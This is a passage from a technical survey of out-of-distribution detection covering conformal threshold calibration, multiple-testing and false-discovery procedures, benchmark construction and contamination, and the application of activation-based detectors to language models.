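With 999 examples, the false alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 99 examples, it follows Beta(5, 95), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The rate would exceed 8% for about one in ten sets of 99 examples, but practically never for sets of 999.

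Novello and colleagues checked the formula on over 530,000 images of house numbers. They split the images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set a 10% threshold on each and measured the false alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution.

Stricter false-alarm targets need more calibration data for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that the spread of the realised false-alarm rate, relative to the target α, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration examples. A 1% target therefore needs about five times as many examples as a 5% target. Even with 1,600 examples, a detector with a 1% target can have a realised rate above 1.5%.

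### Thresholds that hold for the calibration set at hand

A stricter threshold can keep the false alarm rate at or below the target for most calibration sets, not just on average. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter search for the least strict threshold at which, under the Beta distribution, the false alarm rate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being no higher than the target. With 999 calibration examples, a 5% target and δ = 10%, this threshold is the 41st highest calibration score instead of the 50th. The false alarm rate then averages 4.1% and exceeds 5% for at most one calibration set in ten. With 99 examples, the threshold is the 2nd highest score instead of the 5th, and the average rate falls to 2%, so the detector will also miss more OOD inputs. With fewer than 45 examples, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold for this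 guarantee.

This correction works for one target chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues correct all the p-values together, so that with probability 1 − δ the guarantee holds for every target at once. They replace each possible p-value i/(n + 1) with a larger number bᵢ, and they offer four ways to choose these numbers:

- The DKWM correction adds nearly the same amount to every p-value, which is too much for the small ones that raise alarms.
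- The Simes correction adds little to small p-values and much more to large ones.
- The asymptotic correction is fairly tight for all p-values, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set.
- The Monte Carlo correction takes the smaller of the Simes and asymptotic values, then uses simulation to adjust the asymptotic part until the guarantee holds for the actual n.

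With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The Simes correction raises it to 0.0046, the asymptotic correction to about 0.004, and the DKWM formula to about 0.04, although Bates and colleagues put the DKWM value above 0.1 in their text. The Simes correction also raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. With this correction, a detector with a 5% target must use the 33rd highest calibration score as its threshold, compared with the 41st for a single target. The threshold is stricter because the guarantee has to hold even if the target is chosen later.

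### Correcting AUROC and error rates

Benchmark results have the same sampling error, because researchers measure false alarm rates on a finite ID test set. Novello and colleagues apply the Monte Carlo correction to the measured false alarm rate at every threshold, then recompute the metrics. With δ = 1%, they can be 99% confident that the corrected false alarm rates aren't lower than the true rates.

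The table shows some of Novello and colleagues' results on near-OOD test sets, in percent. The error rate, which they call FPR@TPR95, is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. This is not the same as FPR95.

| Detector and ID data | AUROC, measured → corrected | Error rate, measured → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, CIFAR-10 | 90.7 → 89.7 | 34.5 → 36.7 |
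| MSP, CIFAR-10 | 87.7 → 86.6 | 53.6 → 55.8 |
| MSP, CIFAR-100 | 80.4 → 78.9 | 54.7 → 57.0 |
| MSP, ImageNet-200 | 83.3 → 81.9 | 55.3 → 57.7 |

The correction usually lowers AUROC by 1 to 2 points and raises the error rate by 2 to 3 points. Novello and colleagues point out that new methods are often reported as the best by a fraction of a point. The correction can't show whether such small leads are real, because two detectors tested on the same images share much of their sampling error, so the difference between their scores can be more certain than either score. The correction also doesn't account for sampling error in the OOD images or for the choice of OOD sets.

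Corrections are much larger for small test sets. Novello and colleagues also corrected results on ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection tasks. On its small Hepatitis dataset, with δ = 5%, the correction lowered the AUROC of isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, from 70% to 54%.

### Testing several scores at once

A detector that uses several layers or scores could test each one separately and flag an input if any test rejects it. Unlike ViM and other methods that sum scores, this doesn't let a low score cancel a high one. But the false alarms accumulate. If 11 independent scores each had a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would flag 43% of ID inputs.

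The Bonferroni method solves this by dividing the target α by the number of scores K, and it works however the scores depend on one another. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a procedure that also takes account of how many scores look unusual:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the K scores.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
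3. Flag the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for sampling error in the calibration set. With a large enough calibration set, the false alarm rate stays below α with probability 1 − δ. For 11 scores, a 10% target and ε = 1, the procedure flags an input if at least one p-value is at most 0.0015, if at least two are at most 0.003, and so on, up to all 11 at most 0.017. Bonferroni with the same allowance for sampling error flags an input if at least one p-value is at most 0.0045. Bonferroni is therefore better when a single score stands out, while the procedure of Magesh and colleagues is better when at least four scores are moderately unusual.

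Their experiments combine the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and Gram score at each of several layers. A Gram score measures how far the correlations between a layer's activations fall outside the ranges seen in training. The table gives the percentage of OOD images caught at a 10% false alarm rate using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The vote flags an image if at least half of the 11 scores exceed their thresholds.

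| OOD images | Mahalanobis, last layer | Gram, summed | Energy | Vote | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.8 | 96.0 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet | 85.5 | 92.3 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 97.0 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 91.0 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 90.0 | 95.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 97.7 |

The combined test is also more consistent across OOD sets. With a DenseNet, it detected 95% to 98% of OOD images, while energy detected 42% to 97%. Part of the gain comes from using earlier layers. With the ResNet, the five Mahalanobis distances on their own detected 96.9% of the ImageNet images, but only 87.9% of the house-number images.

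Magesh and colleagues took their 5,000 calibration images from the training data of already-trained networks. The networks had probably seen these images, which would break the independence that the guarantee assumes. The measured false alarm rates still stayed within the bound in all the settings they checked.

### Calibrating one combined score

Reehorst and Schniter get a guarantee more simply, by merging all the scores into one number and calibrating that number on held-out ID examples. The guarantee holds however the original scores depend on one another, because the calibration examples go through the same merging step. ViM, PRISM or any other combined score can be given a guarantee this way, so the merging rule affects only how many OOD inputs the detector catches.

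Their rule first converts each score to a value a that follows a standard normal distribution on ID data and is high for unusual inputs. It then adds up

a²/2 if a ≥ ε, and εa − ε²/2 otherwise

with ε = 0.25. An unusual score counts by its square, while an ordinary one hardly counts. For example, two scores of 3 and −3 have a plain sum of zero, the same as two perfectly average scores. Under this rule they add up to about 3.7, compared with −0.06 for the average pair.

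In each of Reehorst and Schniter's three sets of experiments, their rule had a higher average AUROC than every older rule they tried, but its lead over the best of them was at most 0.6 points. With 24 scores, CIFAR-10 as ID data and a 5% false alarm rate, their rule detected 86.2% of OOD images on average over four sets. Stouffer's method, which is the plain sum, detected 86.3%, and Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, detected 86.2%. Bonferroni detected only 79.2%, and a procedure close to that of Magesh and colleagues 80.1%. Adding up evidence from all the scores worked better here than looking for a few very small p-values. These comparisons don't test the guarantee, because Reehorst and Schniter set the thresholds on the test images.

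Using more scores can also make detection worse. When one class of CIFAR-10 served as OOD data and the other nine as ID data, their rule had an average AUROC of 84.5% with four scores based on class probabilities, but 82.4% with all 24.

### Controlling the share of false alarms in a batch

When inputs arrive in large batches, the owner can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged inputs that are ID. This directly addresses the problem of rare OOD inputs. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value in a batch of m inputs is at most αi/m, then flags the i inputs with the smallest p-values.

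The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets. Fisher's method can test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, but it is less robust to this dependence. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version.

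Detecting rare OOD inputs requires a very large calibration set. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains 10 OOD inputs, and the target false discovery rate is 10%. The procedure flags exactly those 10 only if each of their p-values is at most 0.0001. A p-value that small requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly 9,999, each OOD input must score higher than every calibration example.

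OOD inputs may also be concentrated in certain places or times. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use such patterns to catch more of them. Their method pairs every input in the batch with a held-out ID example, called its mirror:

1. Compute conformal p-values for the inputs and their mirrors, using a separate calibration set.
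2. Divide both p-values in a pair by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. The method can learn the weights from the batch, provided that swapping an input with its mirror wouldn't change them.
3. For a threshold t, let R be the number of pairs in which the input has the smaller value and that value is at most t. Let A be the number in which the mirror has the smaller value and that value is at most t.
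4. Choose the largest t for which (1 + A)/R is at most the target, and flag the R inputs.

An ID input and its mirror are equally likely to have the smaller value, so A estimates how many of the R inputs are false alarms. The estimated proportion of false alarms is (A + 1)/R, which is 5% when R = 100 and A = 4. Even when A is zero, R must be at least 20 to meet a 5% target, so the method would flag nothing in a batch with only 10 detectable OOD inputs. It also needs one mirror for each input in the batch.

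Sun, Sun and Zhao tested the method on network traffic records containing 1,000 attacks among roughly 8,000 to 26,000 normal connections. The attacks clustered in certain hours of the working day. The method kept the false discovery rate below its 5% target and found more attacks than methods that ignored the time of day, especially when attacks were rarer. Their main theorem assumes that normal traffic follows the same distribution at every hour. If the distribution varies by hour, a weaker version of the assumption would still allow pairing each connection with a normal one from the same hour.

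### When ID scores drift

A threshold can become outdated even when the calibration set was large and representative. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution, and the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false alarm rate of 5%. If the mean later rises by half a standard deviation, perhaps because a camera lens has become dirty, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false alarm rate rises to about 12.6%. Collecting more examples from before the change wouldn't help, since they would only improve the estimate of the old distribution.

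The owner can monitor the share of flagged inputs without any labels, but that share doesn't show why it changed. If the detector catches 60% of OOD inputs, the same rise from 5% to 12.6% would occur if ID scores stayed the same and about 14% of inputs were now OOD. Recalibrating on recent inputs would be right if the ID scores had drifted, but it would make the detector accept more OOD inputs if those had become more common. Someone has to label some of the inputs to tell these cases apart.

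### Updating the threshold from human labels

With labels collected after deployment, the owner can also control missed OOD inputs, which isn't possible with ID data alone. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) keeps the score fixed and adjusts the threshold to flag as few inputs as possible while holding the share of OOD inputs accepted below a chosen limit. An expert examines the flagged inputs and the classifier handles the rest, so flagging fewer inputs saves the expert's time.

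When the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap, reducing misses can cause many more false alarms. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the detector catches 60% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, it would have to flag 40% of ID inputs.

Yamada and colleagues therefore use the labels to improve the score as well as the threshold:

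1. At first, send every input to a person.
2. Once a threshold is in place, get labels for all flagged inputs and for a random fraction q of the accepted ones.
3. Estimate the share of OOD inputs that the detector would miss at each possible threshold. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts 1/q times, to make up for those nobody checked.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, and choose the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the total below the limit.
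5. After collecting enough new OOD examples, train a new score on them and the ID data. Keep it only if it accepts clearly more ID inputs than the old one.

For example, if people find 90 OOD inputs among the flagged ones and one more among the 10% of accepted inputs they check, the estimated number of misses is 10. The estimated miss rate is then 10/(90 + 10), or 10%.

Yamada and colleagues prove that the miss rate stays below the limit with high probability if the distributions of ID and OOD inputs don't change. If a new kind of OOD input appears, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system has adapted. The proof applies to a variant that estimates the miss rate only from inputs collected after the current score was trained, so every new score needs new labels. The proof also requires a wide margin, which by its formula stays above 5% until people have labelled about 20,000 OOD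 inputs, even with only ten possible thresholds and 90% confidence. If 1 input in 1,000 were OOD, a system with a 5% limit would have to send about 20 million inputs to people before it could accept any on its own.

Few organisations could do that much labelling, least of all in medicine. *CHILD* (2026) instead sets a fixed labelling budget for a stream of medical cases. A doctor diagnoses the case or judges whether it is within the model's intended scope, and the system converts the answer to ID or OOD using a list of the classes the model is meant to handle. The experiments use benchmark labels instead of doctors' answers. With a budget of 2%, a stream of 10,000 cases would get 200 labels, while a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms if nearly all the cases were ID. The system therefore can't ask about every alarm and has to choose which cases to send to a doctor.

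## How benchmarks are built and why rankings change

Researchers test detectors on substitutes for the OOD inputs that will arrive after deployment. In the common practice described by *OpenOOD*, they treat one whole dataset as ID and several datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. They compute AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset and average the results.

The average depends on which datasets it includes. Zhang and colleagues compared the set-ups of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some papers also trained or tuned detectors on the same OOD data they used for testing. Even the first version of OpenOOD supplied training outliers whose classes overlapped with the test classes.

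### OpenOOD v1.5

The newer version fixes the datasets and implements about 40 methods. Two of its four standard benchmarks are:

| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

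Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two popular sets of resized images because visible resizing artifacts make them easy to detect. Each set counts equally within its group, so the 5,879 images in NINCO count as much as the 49,000 in SSB-hard.

No method performed best in every setting. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. ASH removes a large share of a feature vector's entries and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

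| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| k-NN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

For near-OOD images, k-NN was the best post-hoc method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP on ImageNet-1K, where ASH was best. Changing the network also changed the ranking. ASH did much worse with two transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked better with them than with the ResNet.

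### OOD sets that contain ID objects

A photograph can come from a class outside ImageNet-1K and still show an ImageNet-1K object. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. They ignored unclear cases and found these shares of images with ID objects:

| OOD set | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
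| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images belong to a class that matches an ID class under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Others happen to include an ID object. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and pictures of the "striped" texture often show a zebra.

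Contamination limits the score that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a detector separates all true OOD images from ID images and scores contaminated images like other ID images. On a set with 41.6% contamination, its AUROC would be 0.584 × 100 + 0.416 × 50 = 79.2%, and its FPR95 would be about 40%. An AUROC in the low 70s on SSB-hard may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks. The limit isn't strict, because a detector may flag a contaminated image as OOD when the ID object is in the background, and the benchmark counts that as correct.

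That undeserved credit can favour weaker networks. In one example, a vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox, and the benchmark counted its high confidence as an error. A ResNet-50 misclassified the same image as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the detector to flag the image, which counted as a success. Removing the contaminated images from Species improved the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had also made the difference between the two scores look smaller.

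Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they examined every image themselves. They discarded an image if an ID object was even partly visible or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also inspected eleven older sets and released the 2,715 clean images that remained.

NINCO came with the 17 sets of synthetic images on which dividing features by their length fixed the Mahalanobis distance. Some resemble what a broken or covered camera might produce. A method fails on a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each failed on several sets with at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none.

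### Narrow OOD sets

A test set with a single theme can favour one kind of score. Wang and colleagues call this "hackability" and measure it as the gap in AUROC between the best of nine detectors and their average. With a BiT network, the gap was 10.5 points on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O, but 6.1 on iNaturalist and 5.6 on OpenImage-O, which they built to be harder to exploit. The measure is rough because it depends on which nine detectors they compared.

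The labelling started with 125,436 Flickr photographs gathered without a list of class names or tags. For each one, labellers saw the ten ImageNet-1K classes that a classifier considered most likely, with similar example images, and decided whether the photograph belonged to any of them. At least two people labelled each photograph, and the set includes only those they agreed were OOD. Because the labellers checked only ten classes per photograph, an ID object that the classifier overlooked could end up in the set, which may explain some of the remaining 4.9%.

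### Separating new classes from new appearances

OOD photographs usually come from a different collection than the ID photographs, so they can differ in style and quality as well as in content. A detector that responds only to style would seem to recognise new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reduced the differences in style and quality by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

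ImageNet-OOD excludes the ImageNet-1K classes and every category broader or narrower than them. It also excludes all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently (for example, it doesn't list "herbivore" as a category above "cattle"). Choosing classes that people can tell apart from the in-distribution classes took 20 hours, and checking for mislabelled images took another 6. The dataset contains 31,807 images in 637 classes.

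The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the ID images are from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings. A value below 50% means that the detector usually scores a known class in a new style as more out-of-distribution than a new class.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD vs ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
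| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| k-NN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ViM's 4.3-point lead over MSP on OpenImage-O disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, and ASH's 5.5-point lead became a small deficit. None of the nine detectors tested on ImageNet-OOD beat MSP by more than 0.9 points.

The two OOD sets also differ in their classes, so this comparison alone can't show that style explained the lost advantage. Yang and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, which matched groups of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD images by their distance to ImageNet-1K, measured with a separate network. At equal distances, energy and ViM still detected the restyled images more easily than the images of new classes. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's confidence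 stayed at 98%, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that ViM scored as more out-of-distribution than the ostrich fell from over 99% to 61.6%.

Detectors applied to untrained networks with random weights flagged blurred images as OOD and accepted noisy ones as in-distribution, but their results on ImageNet-OOD were close to chance. Detectors can therefore pick up some changes in image quality without any knowledge of the training data.

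OpenOOD v1.5 measures the same weakness by adding restyled and corrupted images to the ID test set. On ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and MSP's score dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%.

### A comparison across networks and training methods

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested whether the network's features matter more than a score's design in determining which score works best. It compared 20 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and TinyImageNet.

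The comparison covered three training methods. The first used the ordinary classification loss and a separate output for confidence. The second trained the network to estimate its confidence by drawing on hints about the correct label, and the third let it abstain for a small reward. The OOD sets were house numbers, textures and several collections of scenes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped these sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space.

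Instead of AUROC, they measured how many errors remain when the classifier answers only its most trusted inputs, averaged over all cut-offs. Any answer to an OOD input counts as an error. They included only ID images that the network classified correctly, so a score gained nothing by flagging ordinary mistakes. The statistical procedure was:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and metric.
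2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Compare every pair of scores with Conover's test, and apply Holm's correction for the number of comparisons.
4. Report the groups of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the winner.

The leading scores were:

| Test data | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | scores from class probabilities | scores from class probabilities |
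| Near-OOD | energy, largest logit | no consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares a feature's direction with those of the class means, fDBD uses the feature's distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and pNML uses the network's output. Subspace scores therefore led on the transformer but not on VGG-13. A tie in this procedure can mean that two scores are equally good or that there were too few results to separate them.

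Networks with similar degrees of neural collapse tended to have similar rankings of scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this to predict a shortlist of scores for a new network from eight measurements of collapse. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18, where it reduced the gap to the best possible score by 51% on near-OOD data and 84% on far-OOD data, compared with always using CTM.

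These figures overstate the practical benefit. Each shortlist contained about four to six scores on average, and the calculation compared the best-performing one with CTM alone. A user without OOD data couldn't identify that score in advance. The predictor also requires the user to specify whether the OOD data will be near, mid or far.

### Tuning on different OOD data

Most detectors have settings, such as the k in k-NN, and researchers usually choose them using some OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the way these settings are chosen can reverse a ranking. They tuned five detectors on images of random noise, then again on held-out classes. For the second tuning, they retrained the network many times without some of its classes, treated the missing classes as OOD, and chose the settings that worked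 best on average.

The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. ReAct caps large feature entries, while VRA and PLF reshape the entries with more flexible functions.

| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 1 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
| k-NN | 1 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| ReAct | 1 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 65.4 | 78.7 |
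| VRA | 3 | 61.1 | 77.4 |

ASH fell from first place to last, and PLF rose from fourth to first. k-NN hardly changed, so the ranking of a detector that is insensitive to its settings can depend on how well the others were tuned.

Mondal and colleagues consider their method generally comparable to OpenOOD's tuning. For the flexible detectors it was sometimes about 3 points worse, as with PLF on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K (91.9% versus 95.3%). OpenOOD has an advantage there because its tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. Settings also may not carry over to other kinds of images. When Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with other detectors on medical and industrial images, they searched for new settings on each benchmark because most of the detectors had been developed on CIFAR or ImageNet.

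### Choosing a different checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. The best detector can differ between two checkpoints with the same architecture and training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Averaged over detectors and eight OOD sets, AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network. Above that, it declined slightly, with a rank correlation of −0.08.

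The decline was pronounced for ReAct but negligible for Gram scores. Training methods that blend images, such as MixUp and CutMix, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, which hurt detectors that depend on those values. A score developed on the standard ResNet-50 may therefore lose its lead on a more accurate ResNet-50. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) found that pre-training also strongly affects which detector works well on a vision transformer.

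Results can change even within a single training run. On CIFAR-100, *GROOD* (2023) reports that the standard deviation of far-OOD AUROC over the last 15 epochs (passes through the training data) was 1.05 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.95 for ViM. *Average of Pruning* (2023) also found sharp changes late in training, and switching to another post-hoc score didn't remove them. For text classifiers, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) warns that conclusions from one network may hold only for that checkpoint and random seed.

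OpenOOD v1.5 averages three training runs on its smaller benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, compared with 0.2 for k-NN. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single published checkpoint, so they don't measure this variation.

### What an average can hide

Adding or removing one OOD set can change which of two detectors ranks higher. In Wang and colleagues' tests on BiT, the residual had a mean AUROC of 84.1% over four sets. KL Matching, which compares the class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, had 83.6%. Without the Textures set, KL Matching would lead by 82.5% to 79.6%. Nobody knows how often a deployed detector will receive images of textures, so neither average is the correct one.

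The average for a single set can also hide failures on particular classes. The best detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on NINCO combined the Mahalanobis distance with a pre-trained vision transformer. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class so users can check the kinds of input that matter to them.

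### Checking a reported gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new score raises mean AUROC on ImageNet-1K by one point. Before relying on it, a reader should check:

1. **Each OOD set separately.** If the gain comes from Textures alone, the score may be useful for textures and little else.
2. **The tuning data.** The older detectors need the same search for good settings as the new one, and none of the tuning images should come from a test collection.
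3. **Other networks.** The gain should hold on a transformer and on networks trained with other methods. If one network was trained several times, the gain should be larger than the variation between runs.
4. **Clean images.** A gain that appears on Places or SSB-hard but not on NINCO may come from flagging ID objects.
5. **Familiar classes in a new style.** If the score flags many more of these images, it may be detecting a change of style.
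6. **The uncertainty of the difference.** The paper should resample the shared test images and recompute the gain each time, instead of giving each AUROC its own margin of error.

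## Applying the tests to activations in language models and world models

An image classifier produces one feature per image and chooses from a fixed list of classes. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 500 tokens produces 16,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A detector has to select or combine some of these vectors before it can compute a distance. There are also no class means to measure distance from, so most detectors fit a single Gaussian to all their reference activations.

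A language model's training data make a poor reference because they cover much of the public internet, and few inputs are plainly unlike all of it. People who build detectors therefore choose a narrower reference set, such as conversations they know to be safe. An input is then in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as that set. An alarm means that an activation is unlike those the reference set produces. The model may still have seen many similar texts in training.

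### Unusual, wrong and harmful

An alarm is direct evidence only that an activation is unusual. It doesn't establish that the model's output is wrong or its behaviour harmful. A model may trigger an alarm while correctly answering a harmless question in a language missing from the reference set. It may also trigger no alarm while making a mistake on a familiar kind of arithmetic problem, or while giving accurate help with an ordinarily worded request that it should have refused. To show that alarms identify wrong outputs, researchers have to check the outputs, and to show that alarms identify harmful behaviour, they need examples of harm.

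### Choosing layers, tokens and a reference set

The best layer depends on the kind of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. Earlier layers separated textures and corrupted photographs from ID images best, while the final layer was best for NINCO and for known classes in new styles. The paper's method, SAID, averages a similarity score over several layers, which avoids having to choose one. Its mean AUROC over eight semantic-shift sets was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven older methods. On a ResNet-50, it led ViM by only 0.3 points. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) instead models how a language model's active features change from one layer to the next.

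The simplest way to combine tokens is to average their vectors, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that this discards evidence from individual tokens. For example, if each activation is a single number, a text with values of 1 and −1 has the same average as one with values of 10 and −10. Averaging also dilutes rare signals. If one token in 100 lies ten standard deviations from the mean and the tokens vary independently, that token shifts the average by only one of the average's own standard deviations. AP-OOD replaces the average with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others.

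Another option is to test each token separately. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors robots controlled by a network that turns images and instructions into movements. It computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token position and uses the largest as the score. A single unusual token can therefore raise the score, but longer texts would tend to score higher even when nothing was wrong.

The reference set determines what an alarm can mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token activations in the second-to-last layer and measures the distance to the nearer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. A familiar kind of unsafe prompt is therefore in-distribution, and a separate classifier has to catch it. The same prompt might raise an alarm if the reference set contained only safe prompts. A Mahalanobis baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026)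 combines the two approaches, taking the mean from safe examples and the covariance from the whole training pool.

### Embedding distance and perplexity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test on generated text, using one network that summarised BBC news articles and another that translated English into French. The obvious score was perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words in its own output. It corresponds to the softmax baseline for classifiers.

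Their alternative averages the final-layer vectors over all tokens, separately for the input and the output. They then used a relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to broad web text from the distance to one fitted to the task's training data. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Task and OOD data | Perplexity | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
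|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 42.4 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Summaries, Reddit stories | 90.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Translation, Koran | 65.7 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| Translation, IT texts | 34.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Translation, law | 39.2 | 38.9 | 35.5 |

Perplexity was lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones, although the summaries were sometimes useless. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Perplexity may not have revealed the problem because a stock phrase like this can be highly predictable.

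Every score failed on the legal texts, which shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The failure did little harm, because the network translated these texts well.

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries and compared the ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. On BBC articles alone, τ was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the output distance. With three unfamiliar datasets added, it was 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for the distance and 0.42 for the two combined. The distance therefore barely predicted which familiar articles the network would summarise badly, but it became useful when some of the articles came from sources that the network handled poorly.

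### Monitoring conversations with a language model

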